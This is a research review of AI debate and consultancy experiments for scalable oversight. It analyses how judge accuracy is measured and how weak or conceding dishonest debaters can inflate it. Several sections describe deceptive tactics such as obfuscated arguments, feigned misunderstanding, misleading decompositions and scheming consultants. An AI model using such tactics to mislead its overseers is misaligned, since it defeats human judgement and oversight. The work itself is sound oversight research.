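This is probably the best evidence that an opponent helps the judge even against a committed dishonest debater. But the difference between debate and consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the group of participants changed over the months.

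In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues reason that more skill would make the first problem less common and the second more common. But they acknowledge that it would also help dishonest debaters.

Michael and colleagues warn that their own dishonest debaters, who were people, may also have been too weak, since they may have missed the best dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Reading a transcript would not settle this, because the reader would have to invent the missing strategy and guess whether it would have worked. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the researchers hid each speech until both were ready, to stop judges from using the delay as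 a clue. The extra time suggests that the dishonest side was harder to argue, but also that the debaters made an effort on it.

With GPT-4 as the debater, judges no longer did better with debate than with consultancy. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges rated how well it engaged with its opponents at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people.

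In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They seem to have taken its clumsy lies as a sign that its answer was wrong. Weak dishonest play therefore made consultancy look better than it should have and left debate little room to improve on it. On this evidence, weak dishonest play can hide debate's advantage over consultancy as well as exaggerate debate's accuracy.

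Michael and colleagues point out that debate was more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%) and consultancy was less accurate (74% versus 80%), as one would expect if debate benefits from skill. But neither difference was statistically significant.

### Paid writers and unhelpful arguments

Two earlier experiments with human writers found no benefit from debate. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced freelancers argued for correct and incorrect answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, whether it was right or wrong.

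The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages chosen for both answers, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the respondents said they distrusted the arguments.

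Neither writer could answer the other, so the researchers suspected that debate might need rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added a rebuttal to each existing argument. They earned a larger bonus if their side won with the wrong answer.

The writers could be inventive. One question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The other side said that no bounty hunters appear in the story. The writer defending the answer inferred them from the ship's masters wanting their captives unharmed.

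Sixteen judges, picked for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. After reading the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw only the story and the selected passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When given stronger reasons to abstain if unsure, judges were right 64.7% of the time with the arguments and 66.7% without them. None of these differences was significant.

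Two people rated the quality of each argument in a sample of the material out of 10. Arguments for correct answers scored higher, though the average for all arguments was above 7. So truth had some advantage when writers had every reason to argue well for both sides, but that advantage didn't make the judges more accurate.

These experiments count against the claim that arguing brings out the truth when both sides are committed. They count less against debate as Khan and colleagues measured it. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, half of the selected passages came from writers defending the wrong answer, and judges still did better with the passages than without them. Judges in the later studies get such passages only through the debate, so comparing them with judges who get no help counts the value of the passages as part of the value of debate. Parrish and colleagues gave the same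 passages to both groups of judges and measured only what the arguments added. Their result agrees quite well with the finding that model judges do better when debaters only quote.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

A more serious challenge comes from experiments designed to break debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

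Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended to misunderstand awkward questions, asked new ones and repeated their most compelling points. Sometimes they broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. These tactics are very different from the hedging of a safety-trained model.

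Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. The debaters had to pick one disputed claim and argue only about that, then pick a claim within it, and so on until the judge could decide a narrow point. A debater could also question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, to expose shifts of meaning. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.

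The rules did not stop a dishonest debater from presenting an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained an error but could not find it. In the example about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range had the wrong count. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to challenge, and a wrong guess would have lost him the debate.

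Such an argument can arise as follows. Suppose a claim F is false. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that neither side can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without settling A. With suitable choices, the dishonest debater can split both claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a claim challenged at random has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

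The honest debater could tell the judge that such an argument looks suspicious, but a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a correct argument that is also long and complicated. Michael and colleagues report that Barnes and Christiano saw this problem in their later physics debates and named it "obfuscated arguments".

These experiments were small and used questions chosen to be difficult for debate, so we can't infer from them how often such arguments would succeed elsewhere. But they show that skilled people can find a dishonest strategy that an honest opponent with the same knowledge cannot answer. Sixteen drafts from GPT-4-Turbo, limited to 150 words each, were very unlikely to contain such a strategy.

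### Differences besides commitment

Debate can succeed even when the dishonest side really tries, as it did in the human debates at New York University. The studies also differ in many other ways, so the dishonest side's effort may not explain their different results.

| Study | Who argued | What the judge could consult | Form of the exchange | Standard of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
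| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Verified quotations | Three rounds | A single consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly competitive debaters | Verified quotations | As many rounds as the judge wanted, with questions | A single consultant |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | The whole story, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | The same passages without arguments |
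| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | The whole story, for up to five minutes | One argument and one rebuttal per side | The same passages without arguments |
| Barnes and colleagues | Researchers and contractors | No source text | Free-form, later structured | More than 90% correct |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit from debate when the paid writers' arguments had none. First, their judges could not skim the story and had to rely on the debaters. Second, the judges could ask questions. Third, a debate could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure, whereas the paid writers never had to defend a rebuttal. The second and third reasons can't explain the results with GPT-4-Turbo, since debate also beat consultancy when the number of rounds was fixed and the judge asked nothing. The judge's access to the story and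 the choice of baseline are therefore likelier reasons.

In a QuALITY debate, an honest debater can often expose a false claim with one verified passage from the story. A debater in the physics debates has no such text to cite and must lead the judge through unfamiliar concepts. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates, and they list evidence from a text among the ways those debates differ from the physics debates.

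Khan and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge gets verifiable evidence.

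## The view that weak liars inflate the measured benefit

If a dishonest debater admits that its answer is wrong, the judge can pick the right one without weighing any arguments, and the experimenter records a success for debate. Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model gives up every time it has to defend the incorrect answer and judge accuracy is 100%. The method would still be useless in practice, where nobody has an answer key and the model may not know the correct answer either.

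People who hold this view claim that judges' accuracy against models that resist lying doesn't predict how accurate judges would be against models that lie readily. This doesn't require claiming that debate fails. Khan and colleagues accept the point about their own safety-trained debaters. *Confirmation bias* raises a similar doubt in a footnote, that a model may not argue effectively for an incorrect answer, particularly after fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers.

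Researchers can also accidentally weaken the dishonest side while trying to improve their debaters. If they select prompts by judge accuracy, a prompt that makes the dishonest debater concede more often will look like an improvement. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to optimise for Elo rating, averaged over both sides. For example, suppose a debater beats a fixed opponent 80% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. It wins 60% overall, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If it starts to concede a random quarter of its debates with the wrong answer, its win rate with that answer falls to 30% and its overall win rate to 55%. Its lead shrinks to about 35 points, even though judges become more accurate when it debates a copy of itself.

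### How much concessions add

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. The numbers are illustrative. Let A be the judge's accuracy against a committed dishonest debater and c the concession rate. The judge is right in every debate with a concession and in a share A of the others, so the experimenter measures

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c)A

If A is 70% and the dishonest debater concedes in 20% of debates, the measured accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76, so concessions add six percentage points.

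Khan and colleagues also measured 76% with their best model judge, but the match is a coincidence. They describe self-defeating behaviour on QuALITY as rare, so their concession rate was probably well below 20%. Solving the formula for A gives A = (measured accuracy − c)/(1 − c). If dishonest debaters conceded in 5% of those debates, the judge's accuracy against committed ones would be about 75%. They would have to have conceded in 48% for that accuracy to fall to 54%, which the same judge achieved in consultancy. Open concessions are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole result.

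Hedges and hints are harder to rule out. They help the judge less than a confession, but they may occur in many more debates. If half the dishonest debaters hedge, and this raises the judge's accuracy in their debates from 70% to 82%, the measured accuracy is again 76%. An experimenter who counted only open concessions would miss this increase.

### Which debates contain the concessions

The formula assumes that concessions occur at random. Suppose instead that the judge would have been right in a share K of the conceded debates anyway. Concessions then add c(1 − K) to the measured accuracy.

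Concessions don't inflate measured accuracy if debaters concede only where the judge would have been right anyway. But if they concede only where a committed debater would have fooled the judge, a concession rate of 20% adds 20 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 70% is measured as 90%. A measured accuracy of 76% with the same concession rate could therefore reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 76%.

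The true value of K depends on why models concede. If a debater concedes because it can't find a convincing case, a committed debater would probably have had a poor case on the same question too, and the judge would often have rejected it. K is then high and the inflation small. But a debater might also concede because it recognises that its answer is false, even when it could have made a good case. On QuALITY, a passage can make the truth obvious to a model that has read the story, while the judge knows nothing about that passage. K could then be much lower.

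An experimenter could estimate K by giving the conceded questions to debaters that don't concede, such as people, and having fresh judges decide them.

### Consultancy gains too

Researchers often report how much more accurate judges are in debate than in consultancy, and concessions affect accuracy in both. In consultancy, they affect only the half of the sessions in which the consultant has the wrong answer. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time when the consultant has the right answer and 25% of the time when it has the wrong one. If 20% of the consultants with wrong answers concede, and judges are always right when that happens, accuracy across the wrong-answer sessions rises from 25% to 40% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40).

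| Illustrative judge accuracy | No concessions | 20% of dishonest players concede |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 70% | 76% |
| Consultancy, right answer | 85% | 85% |
| Consultancy, wrong answer | 25% | 40% |
| Consultancy, average | 55% | 62.5% |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 15 points | 13.5 points |

Concessions can raise debate's score and still make its lead over consultancy look smaller. A liar without an opponent fools the judge more often, so the judge gains more when that liar confesses. If W is the judge's accuracy with consultants who have the wrong answer, concessions add c(1 − A) to accuracy in debate and c(1 − W)/2 to accuracy in consultancy.

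The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment provide realistic values. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and disbelieved 60% of the dishonest consultants. If one in ten of the dishonest debaters and consultants had conceded, judge accuracy would have risen by 2 percentage points in consultancy and 1.6 in debate.

These calculations assume that consultants and debaters concede equally often. But a debater has to read its opponent's evidence, which may make it more likely to concede. In the table's example, debate's measured lead stays at 15 points if consultants concede four-fifths as often as debaters. If they concede less often, the experiment exaggerates the lead. With a concession rate of 20% in debate and 5% in consultancy, the measured lead grows to about 19 points.

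When experimenters compare debate with a judge who gets no help, all six points count as a benefit of debate, because that judge reads no arguments and so can't receive a concession.

### Models concede to what they believe

The honest debater can also concede, because a model doesn't know which answer the experimenter has marked as correct. If it gives up when it believes its assigned answer is wrong, it will sometimes give up a correct one, and the judge will then pick the wrong answer.

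Let q be the share of questions that the debater would answer correctly by itself. If it always concedes when it disbelieves its assigned answer, the judge is right exactly when the model is right, and judge accuracy equals q. If a concession by either side occurs in a share c of debates, again at random, then

measured accuracy = cq + (1 − c)A

The earlier formula assumes that the model knows every answer. With A at 70% and c at 20%, a debater that knows 90% of the answers gives a measured accuracy of 74%. One that knows only 60% gives 68%, which is below A, so its concessions make debate look worse than it is.

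Concessions therefore move the judge's accuracy closer to the debater's. A judge who relies on them learns the model's opinion, which anyone could get by asking the model. This is useful if the model is honest and well informed, but a deceptive model would not volunteer its opinion.

On QuALITY, knowing which answer a debater believes helps the judge a great deal. If GPT-4-Turbo's debaters had always conceded in favor of the answer they believed, the judge's accuracy would have been about 92.5%, the model's own accuracy when it has the story, instead of 76%. Debate would have seemed very effective, even though the judge would not have evaluated any disputed claims.

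### Debates with nothing hidden

Concessions have a different effect when the judge knows as much as the debaters. Khan and colleagues first ran such debates on several other datasets, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. They hoped that debate would make GPT-4 more accurate than it was when answering the questions directly.

Debate did not help. The transcripts mostly added noise to GPT-4's decisions where it already answered well, and the debaters could not produce valid arguments where it answered badly. The researchers spent only a few weeks on these tests and did not train the debaters, so they don't regard the failure as strong evidence against debate.

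Concessions offer another possible explanation, at least on MMLU, where Khan and colleagues saw self-defeating behaviour. If one model both debates and judges, and nothing is hidden, q is also its accuracy when it answers directly, so every concession pulls the result towards the baseline that debate has to beat. Suppose the model answers 80% of the questions correctly by itself and a debate between committed copies would raise this to 90%. If half of the debates contain a concession, the experimenter measures 85%, which is only half the gain. If committed debate would instead lower accuracy to 70%, the same share of concessions would halve the measured loss, giving 75%.

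Concessions can't produce an apparent gain unless the debater knows more than the judge. On a task where the debater doesn't, a null result may therefore be weak evidence about debate, and a positive result can't come from concessions alone.

The early failures also limit how far the QuALITY result generalises. The researchers turned to QuALITY only after those failures, so the result is stronger evidence that debate works on at least one task than that it works on a typical one.

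A more natural test might have a weaker model judge debates between stronger ones on physics questions, and compare its accuracy with what it achieves answering alone. This was hard to do in early 2024, when only the most capable models could judge debates usefully and they were too close in ability to the debaters. The gap between models is wider now, but the test would still need debaters committed to defending their assigned answers. If the stronger model conceded whenever it disbelieved its answer, the judge's accuracy would just reflect the stronger model's.

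### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think that judge accuracy is the wrong measure altogether. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would achieve high accuracy. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Yet OpenTrust involves no oversight, and a debate in which models always concede to the answer they believe amounts to the same thing.

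Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the agent argues for that. In consultancy, these come from two separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero, which is correct because the agent gains nothing by being honest.

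In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the transcript is the same whichever copy one scores, so p_false is 1 − p_true. The ASD therefore contains the same information as the judge's probability for the correct answer.

The ASD scores each side separately, which corrects for a model's preference for the true side but not for a model that argues the false side badly. A concession on the false side pushes p_false towards zero, which raises the ASD and makes lying look ineffective. Because the ASD uses logarithms, a few concessions can dominate the average. If the judge gives a conceded answer a probability of 0.01 and believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8, the ASD on that question is about 4.4, or 15 times the value in the example above.

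In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and can't become infinite. Their formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false). If we treat the accuracies in the illustrative table as probabilities, a concession rate of 20% raises the ASD from 0.80 to 1.04 for debate and from 0.20 to 0.50 for consultancy. Debate's lead falls from 0.60 to 0.54, the same 10% reduction as before. The reductions match because this version of the ASD is four times the average probability of the correct answer, minus two, so concessions reduce debate's lead by the same proportion on both measures.

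The researchers acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on the assumption that current models can simulate dishonest behaviour "reasonably well".

They tested debate on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the two Claude models debated both with and without a calculator. The ASD was 1.37 to 1.42 for the four versions of debate, 1.24 for the judge with no help, and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. On average, then, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of about 85% after a debate and 81% with no help.

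Concessions in about a fifth of the debates would be enough to produce that small difference, even if debate had no other effect. The researchers did not count concessions. Their questions were also mathematical word problems, like those on which Khan and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often revealed that they were lying.

The consultancy scores suggest that the same models could lie well, since judges believed consultants with the wrong answer almost as readily as those with the right one. However, the consultants and the debaters had different prompts. In a fourth protocol, Propaganda, an agent used the debaters' prompt to write a single argument without an opponent. Propaganda's ASD was 1.23, so agents were far less successful with wrong answers than in consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this is because consultants manipulate the judge when it asks them questions.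 But the debaters' prompt may instead have produced weaker lies, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The benchmark also appears to confirm Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare the ASD with an "expected agent score", which averages the agent's scores on the two sides and gives more weight to the side where it scores higher. In debate, the two measures rise together. But if both debaters are copies of one model, p_true determines both measures, and as long as the judge favours the truth, increasing p_true raises both. The same pattern would appear if the agents differed only in how often they conceded. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating each debater against other debaters.

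Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work use the worst ASD on any question instead of the average. This would also make concessions less of a problem, because conceding many questions would no longer obscure the few on which a debater lies successfully.

### Looking for concessions in recent experiments

Correcting a result for concessions requires knowing how often they occur, but none of the following studies gives a concession rate among its main results.

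| Study | Debaters | How the experimenters got a case for the wrong answer | Measures against concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 | Nearly identical prompts for both sides | Best distractors and repeated changes to prompts |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 | A prompt to argue for the assigned answer whether or not it seems true | A warning that weak effort would invalidate the experiment |
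| *Confirmation bias* | GPT-3.5 | A prompt to argue for each answer | None described |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | An assigned statement and a general stance to go with it | A rule that arguments must stay consistent with the stance |

Without a count of concessions, one has to look for signs of them in the judges' answers. *Confirmation bias* reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help them answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, before talking to it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

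People who read both of GPT-3.5's arguments moved less towards the model's own answer than people who read neither. In an exploratory analysis, they also did better on the questions the model got wrong. If GPT-3.5 had argued weakly against its own opinion, reading both arguments should have moved people towards that opinion, whether it was right or wrong. So GPT-3.5 seems to have made a real case for answers it would not have given itself, although a reminder that there were two sides might have had a similar effect.

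The paper recommends testing whether an oversight method beats deferring to the model. This test can also help detect inflation, because a judge who relies on concessions is deferring to the debater. In this experiment, neither group did better than the model alone.

Carro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, and the false one is that it was the first petascale machine, which would be a thousand times slower. Human judges chose the true statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 49%.

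Concessions alone could explain the improvement if the concession rate were about 28%. But the same rate in consultancy should have raised accuracy there by about seven points, and accuracy fell. This comparison is suggestive at best, because each condition had only about 100 judges on average.

The language-model judges in the same study provide a tighter limit on how often the dishonest debater openly conceded. The researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built an exascale computer. GPT-5.2 with such a belief chose the true statement 17% of the time before the debate and 6% of the time afterwards. If it had accepted every concession from the dishonest debater, no more than about 6% of the debates could have contained one. A judge instructed to hold a belief might ignore a concession, but the instructions also allowed it to change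 its mind for strong enough reasons, and an admission from the debater on its own side would seem to be a strong reason. Open concessions were therefore probably rare, perhaps because of the rule about consistency. These results don't show how hard the dishonest debater tried in other respects.

Carro and colleagues compare their results with those of Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also grouped human and model judges by their prior beliefs but used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Weak dishonest play could be a greater risk with these topics, because developers have particular reason to train models not to spread false claims about them. In both studies, models without an assigned belief were more accurate than people after a debate. Carro and colleagues think this probably reflects what the models already know, so it does not measure how much the debaters helped.

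The false beliefs also created models that could defend a wrong answer without reluctance. After reading a debate, panels of three judges discussed it. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels that mixed different models, however, lone judges abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones (19% versus 26%). This reversal was clearly significant only in panels of seven, and a judge under pressure from a majority is in a different position from a debater who faces one opponent.

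## The view that debaters should choose their own side

Concessions and half-hearted lies occur when an experimenter makes a model defend an answer it would not have given. A deployed model usually picks its own answer and then argues for it. Some researchers therefore think that assigning sides, which Elasky and colleagues call "forced false advocacy", makes debate experiments unrepresentative. On this view, the more realistic danger is a model that has settled on a wrong answer and persuades the judge to accept it.

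### Open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its own side, even if it might be scheming (trying to mislead its overseers). His procedure trains the consultant as follows.

1. The consultant picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. A trusted non-expert reads the justification and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
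4. The consultant receives that estimate as its reward.

After training, the user asks the consultant to pick an answer and accepts it. In ordinary consultancy, the consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer and the non-expert makes the final decision.

Roger argues that the reward forces even a scheming consultant to be honest. If the consultant's best case for the correct answer is more convincing than its best case for the incorrect one, and the consultant knows this, it gets the most reward by arguing for the truth, whatever its other goals. If the two cases are equally convincing, a schemer can choose the wrong answer every time without losing any reward, whereas ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that nobody should consult an AI on such a question.

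Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the convincingness of each case varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.1 for the correct answer and −0.1 for the incorrect one. In a debate, the correct answer wins only if its case is more convincing, which happens about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the correct answer. He concedes that this model unrealistically assumes that two arguments are equally convincing side by side and alone.

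A commenter on the post objected to this. One can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who sees only one might accept it. A judge who sees both has to compare them. The true side may therefore have an advantage in debate but not in consultancy, in which case training would not push the consultant towards the truth. Roger agreed that interaction between arguments will often matter for very capable AIs, but said that experiments would have to show when.

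Weak lying is also a problem for Roger's argument, in which c_i stands for the best case the consultant *could* make for the wrong answer. Training reinforces only what a model has already tried, so a consultant that never tries a strong lie might end up honest even though lying would have earned a higher reward. Roger lists this among the weaknesses that open consultancy shares with debate.

### Open debate

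Another commenter, who had worked on the earlier debate experiments, pointed out that a model trained through debate would also choose its answer, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open debate. The even split between right and wrong answers was a measurement choice that kept judges from scoring well simply by deferring to an accurate model.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made this comparison. Their open debate works as follows.

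1. The researchers ask the debater model the question directly and record its answer.
2. The copy that defends this answer becomes the "protagonist".
3. The other copy, the "antagonist", has to defend the remaining answer.
4. The two copies debate, and the judge picks an answer.

The researchers reused their existing debates, in which sides were assigned, and labelled as the protagonist whichever debater was defending the model's own answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They did not train the consultant as Roger had proposed, and the judge made the final decision. Because the prompts always gave the model an answer to defend, the experiment cannot show whether choosing freely would have changed how it argued.

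### Nine tasks and four judges

The assigned debates are informative on their own because they cover far more kinds of question than QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three were "extractive" tasks, in which the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA whose hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five were "closed" tasks, with no hidden text: ordinary GPQA, MMLU, GSM8K, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ninth dataset had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

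Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. Debates had three rounds in which both debaters argued simultaneously, and on each turn the model chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. The results were mixed when debate was compared with judges answering alone, without any hidden text.

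| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, extractive tasks | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge on the questions with images, and it did not do significantly better or worse with debate than when answering alone. On extractive tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the text.

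These results limit how much concessions could have inflated accuracy on the closed tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 84% of those questions correctly by itself. If its debaters had often conceded to the answer they believed, weaker judges should have scored well above their unaided accuracy, assuming that accuracy was below 84%. But GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing as judges.

Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters on one-round debates. All five were rated higher when arguing honestly, but this advantage grew only slightly with overall persuasiveness on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Choosing from four drafts seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive without making judges noticeably more accurate. The trend that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may therefore not extend far beyond tasks with a hidden text.

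### Signs of weak lying

Kenton and colleagues briefly discuss safety training. They note that RLHF had trained their models for honesty, among other qualities, and that this "may hamper the dishonest consultant/debater". They say it would be interesting to repeat the study with helpful-only models. They do not report a concession rate.

Some of their design choices probably made the wrong answers hard to defend. In multiple-choice datasets, they generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one instead of the best distractor. In the extractive version of GPQA, the dishonest debater had to find support for its answer in a text explaining why the other answer was right.

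The prompts also differed. They told consultants that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty" and told them to remind themselves, before writing, how important it was not to concede. The opening prompt for debaters included neither instruction. If this made consultants lie with more commitment than debaters did, it would have exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy.

The printed transcripts show dishonest players trying hard to defend their answers. One consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. When the judge asked for the player's name, it replied that the records might be hard to find, and it did not back down when the judge pressed again. A dishonest debater with an obviously flawed answer attacked the question's premises, which the researchers call a "spirited defence".

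The researchers also analysed 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as the judge, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. In half of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this. But a sample of the judge's mistakes gives little evidence of how common weak lying was, because a dishonest debater that conceded would usually have lost, and its debate would not have been in the sample.

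### How often judges followed a wrong choice

When asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer to 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges followed the consultant's choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they followed correct choices somewhat less often than in open consultancy, and wrong choices much less often. Kenton and colleagues plot the judges' rates without stating the percentages. They revised the plots in July 2024, after comments from Roger prompted them to look for bugs. The main change was higher judge accuracy in open consultancy.

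Overall accuracy can conceal this benefit of debate. If the model chooses correctly on a share q of questions, and the judge follows a share R of its right choices and a share W of its wrong ones, then

judge accuracy = qR + (1 − q)(1 − W)

Suppose that judges follow 90% of the model's choices in open consultancy, whether right or wrong, and in open debate follow 80% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones. If the model chooses the right answer 88% of the time, judges are right 80% of the time in open consultancy and 76% in open debate, even though they catch five times as many of the model's mistakes in debate. If the model chooses the right answer only 71% of the time, debate leads by 71% to 67%. The measured results fit this pattern fairly well. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on the extractive tasks, where the model was most often right, while on the other tasks the strongest judge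 was about equally accurate with both.

Comparing open and assigned consultancy gives some evidence on whether models argue badly for answers they disbelieve. When the consultant had a wrong answer, judges were fooled more often in open consultancy, where the model believed that answer, than in assigned consultancy, where it usually didn't. A reluctance to lie would produce this difference, but Kenton and colleagues suggest that it arises because questions the model gets wrong are harder than average and so more likely to mislead the judge too. When the consultant had the correct answer, judges were about equally accurate in both protocols, even though some assigned consultants disbelieved the answer. That is mild evidence against a strong effect of belief, but these consultants were too few to shift the average much.

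### The opponent still has no choice

In open consultancy, the only speaker defends an answer it believes, so the model never has to argue against its own beliefs. In open debate, this is true only of the protagonist. When the protagonist chooses correctly, the antagonist must defend a wrong answer that the model also believes is wrong, and this is the situation in which safety-trained models concede or hedge. The protagonist chose correctly in 88% of the extractive debates.

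If the protagonist has chosen wrongly, the antagonist must defend the correct answer while believing it is false. A model that is reluctant to argue against its beliefs will argue for that answer badly when the judge most needs a good argument for it.

In both cases, a reluctant antagonist makes the judge more likely to follow the protagonist. Suppose again that judges would follow 80% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones if both debaters were committed. If the antagonist concedes in a random fifth of the debates, these figures rise to 84% and 60%. Open debate would then look better than it is at confirming right answers and worse than it is at catching wrong ones. So if anything, Kenton and colleagues may have underestimated the advantage they found in catching mistakes.

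One way around this is to let the opponent choose a side too. In Elasky and colleagues' version, a proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. Compared with open consultancy, the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. For those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often.

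This format doesn't require anyone to lie, but that also means it can't show how a judge copes with a good liar. Judges in the successful pairs scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so much of the gain apparently came from adopting the opinion of a sincere, better-informed critic. Critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, which may happen when two copies of one model share a mistake.

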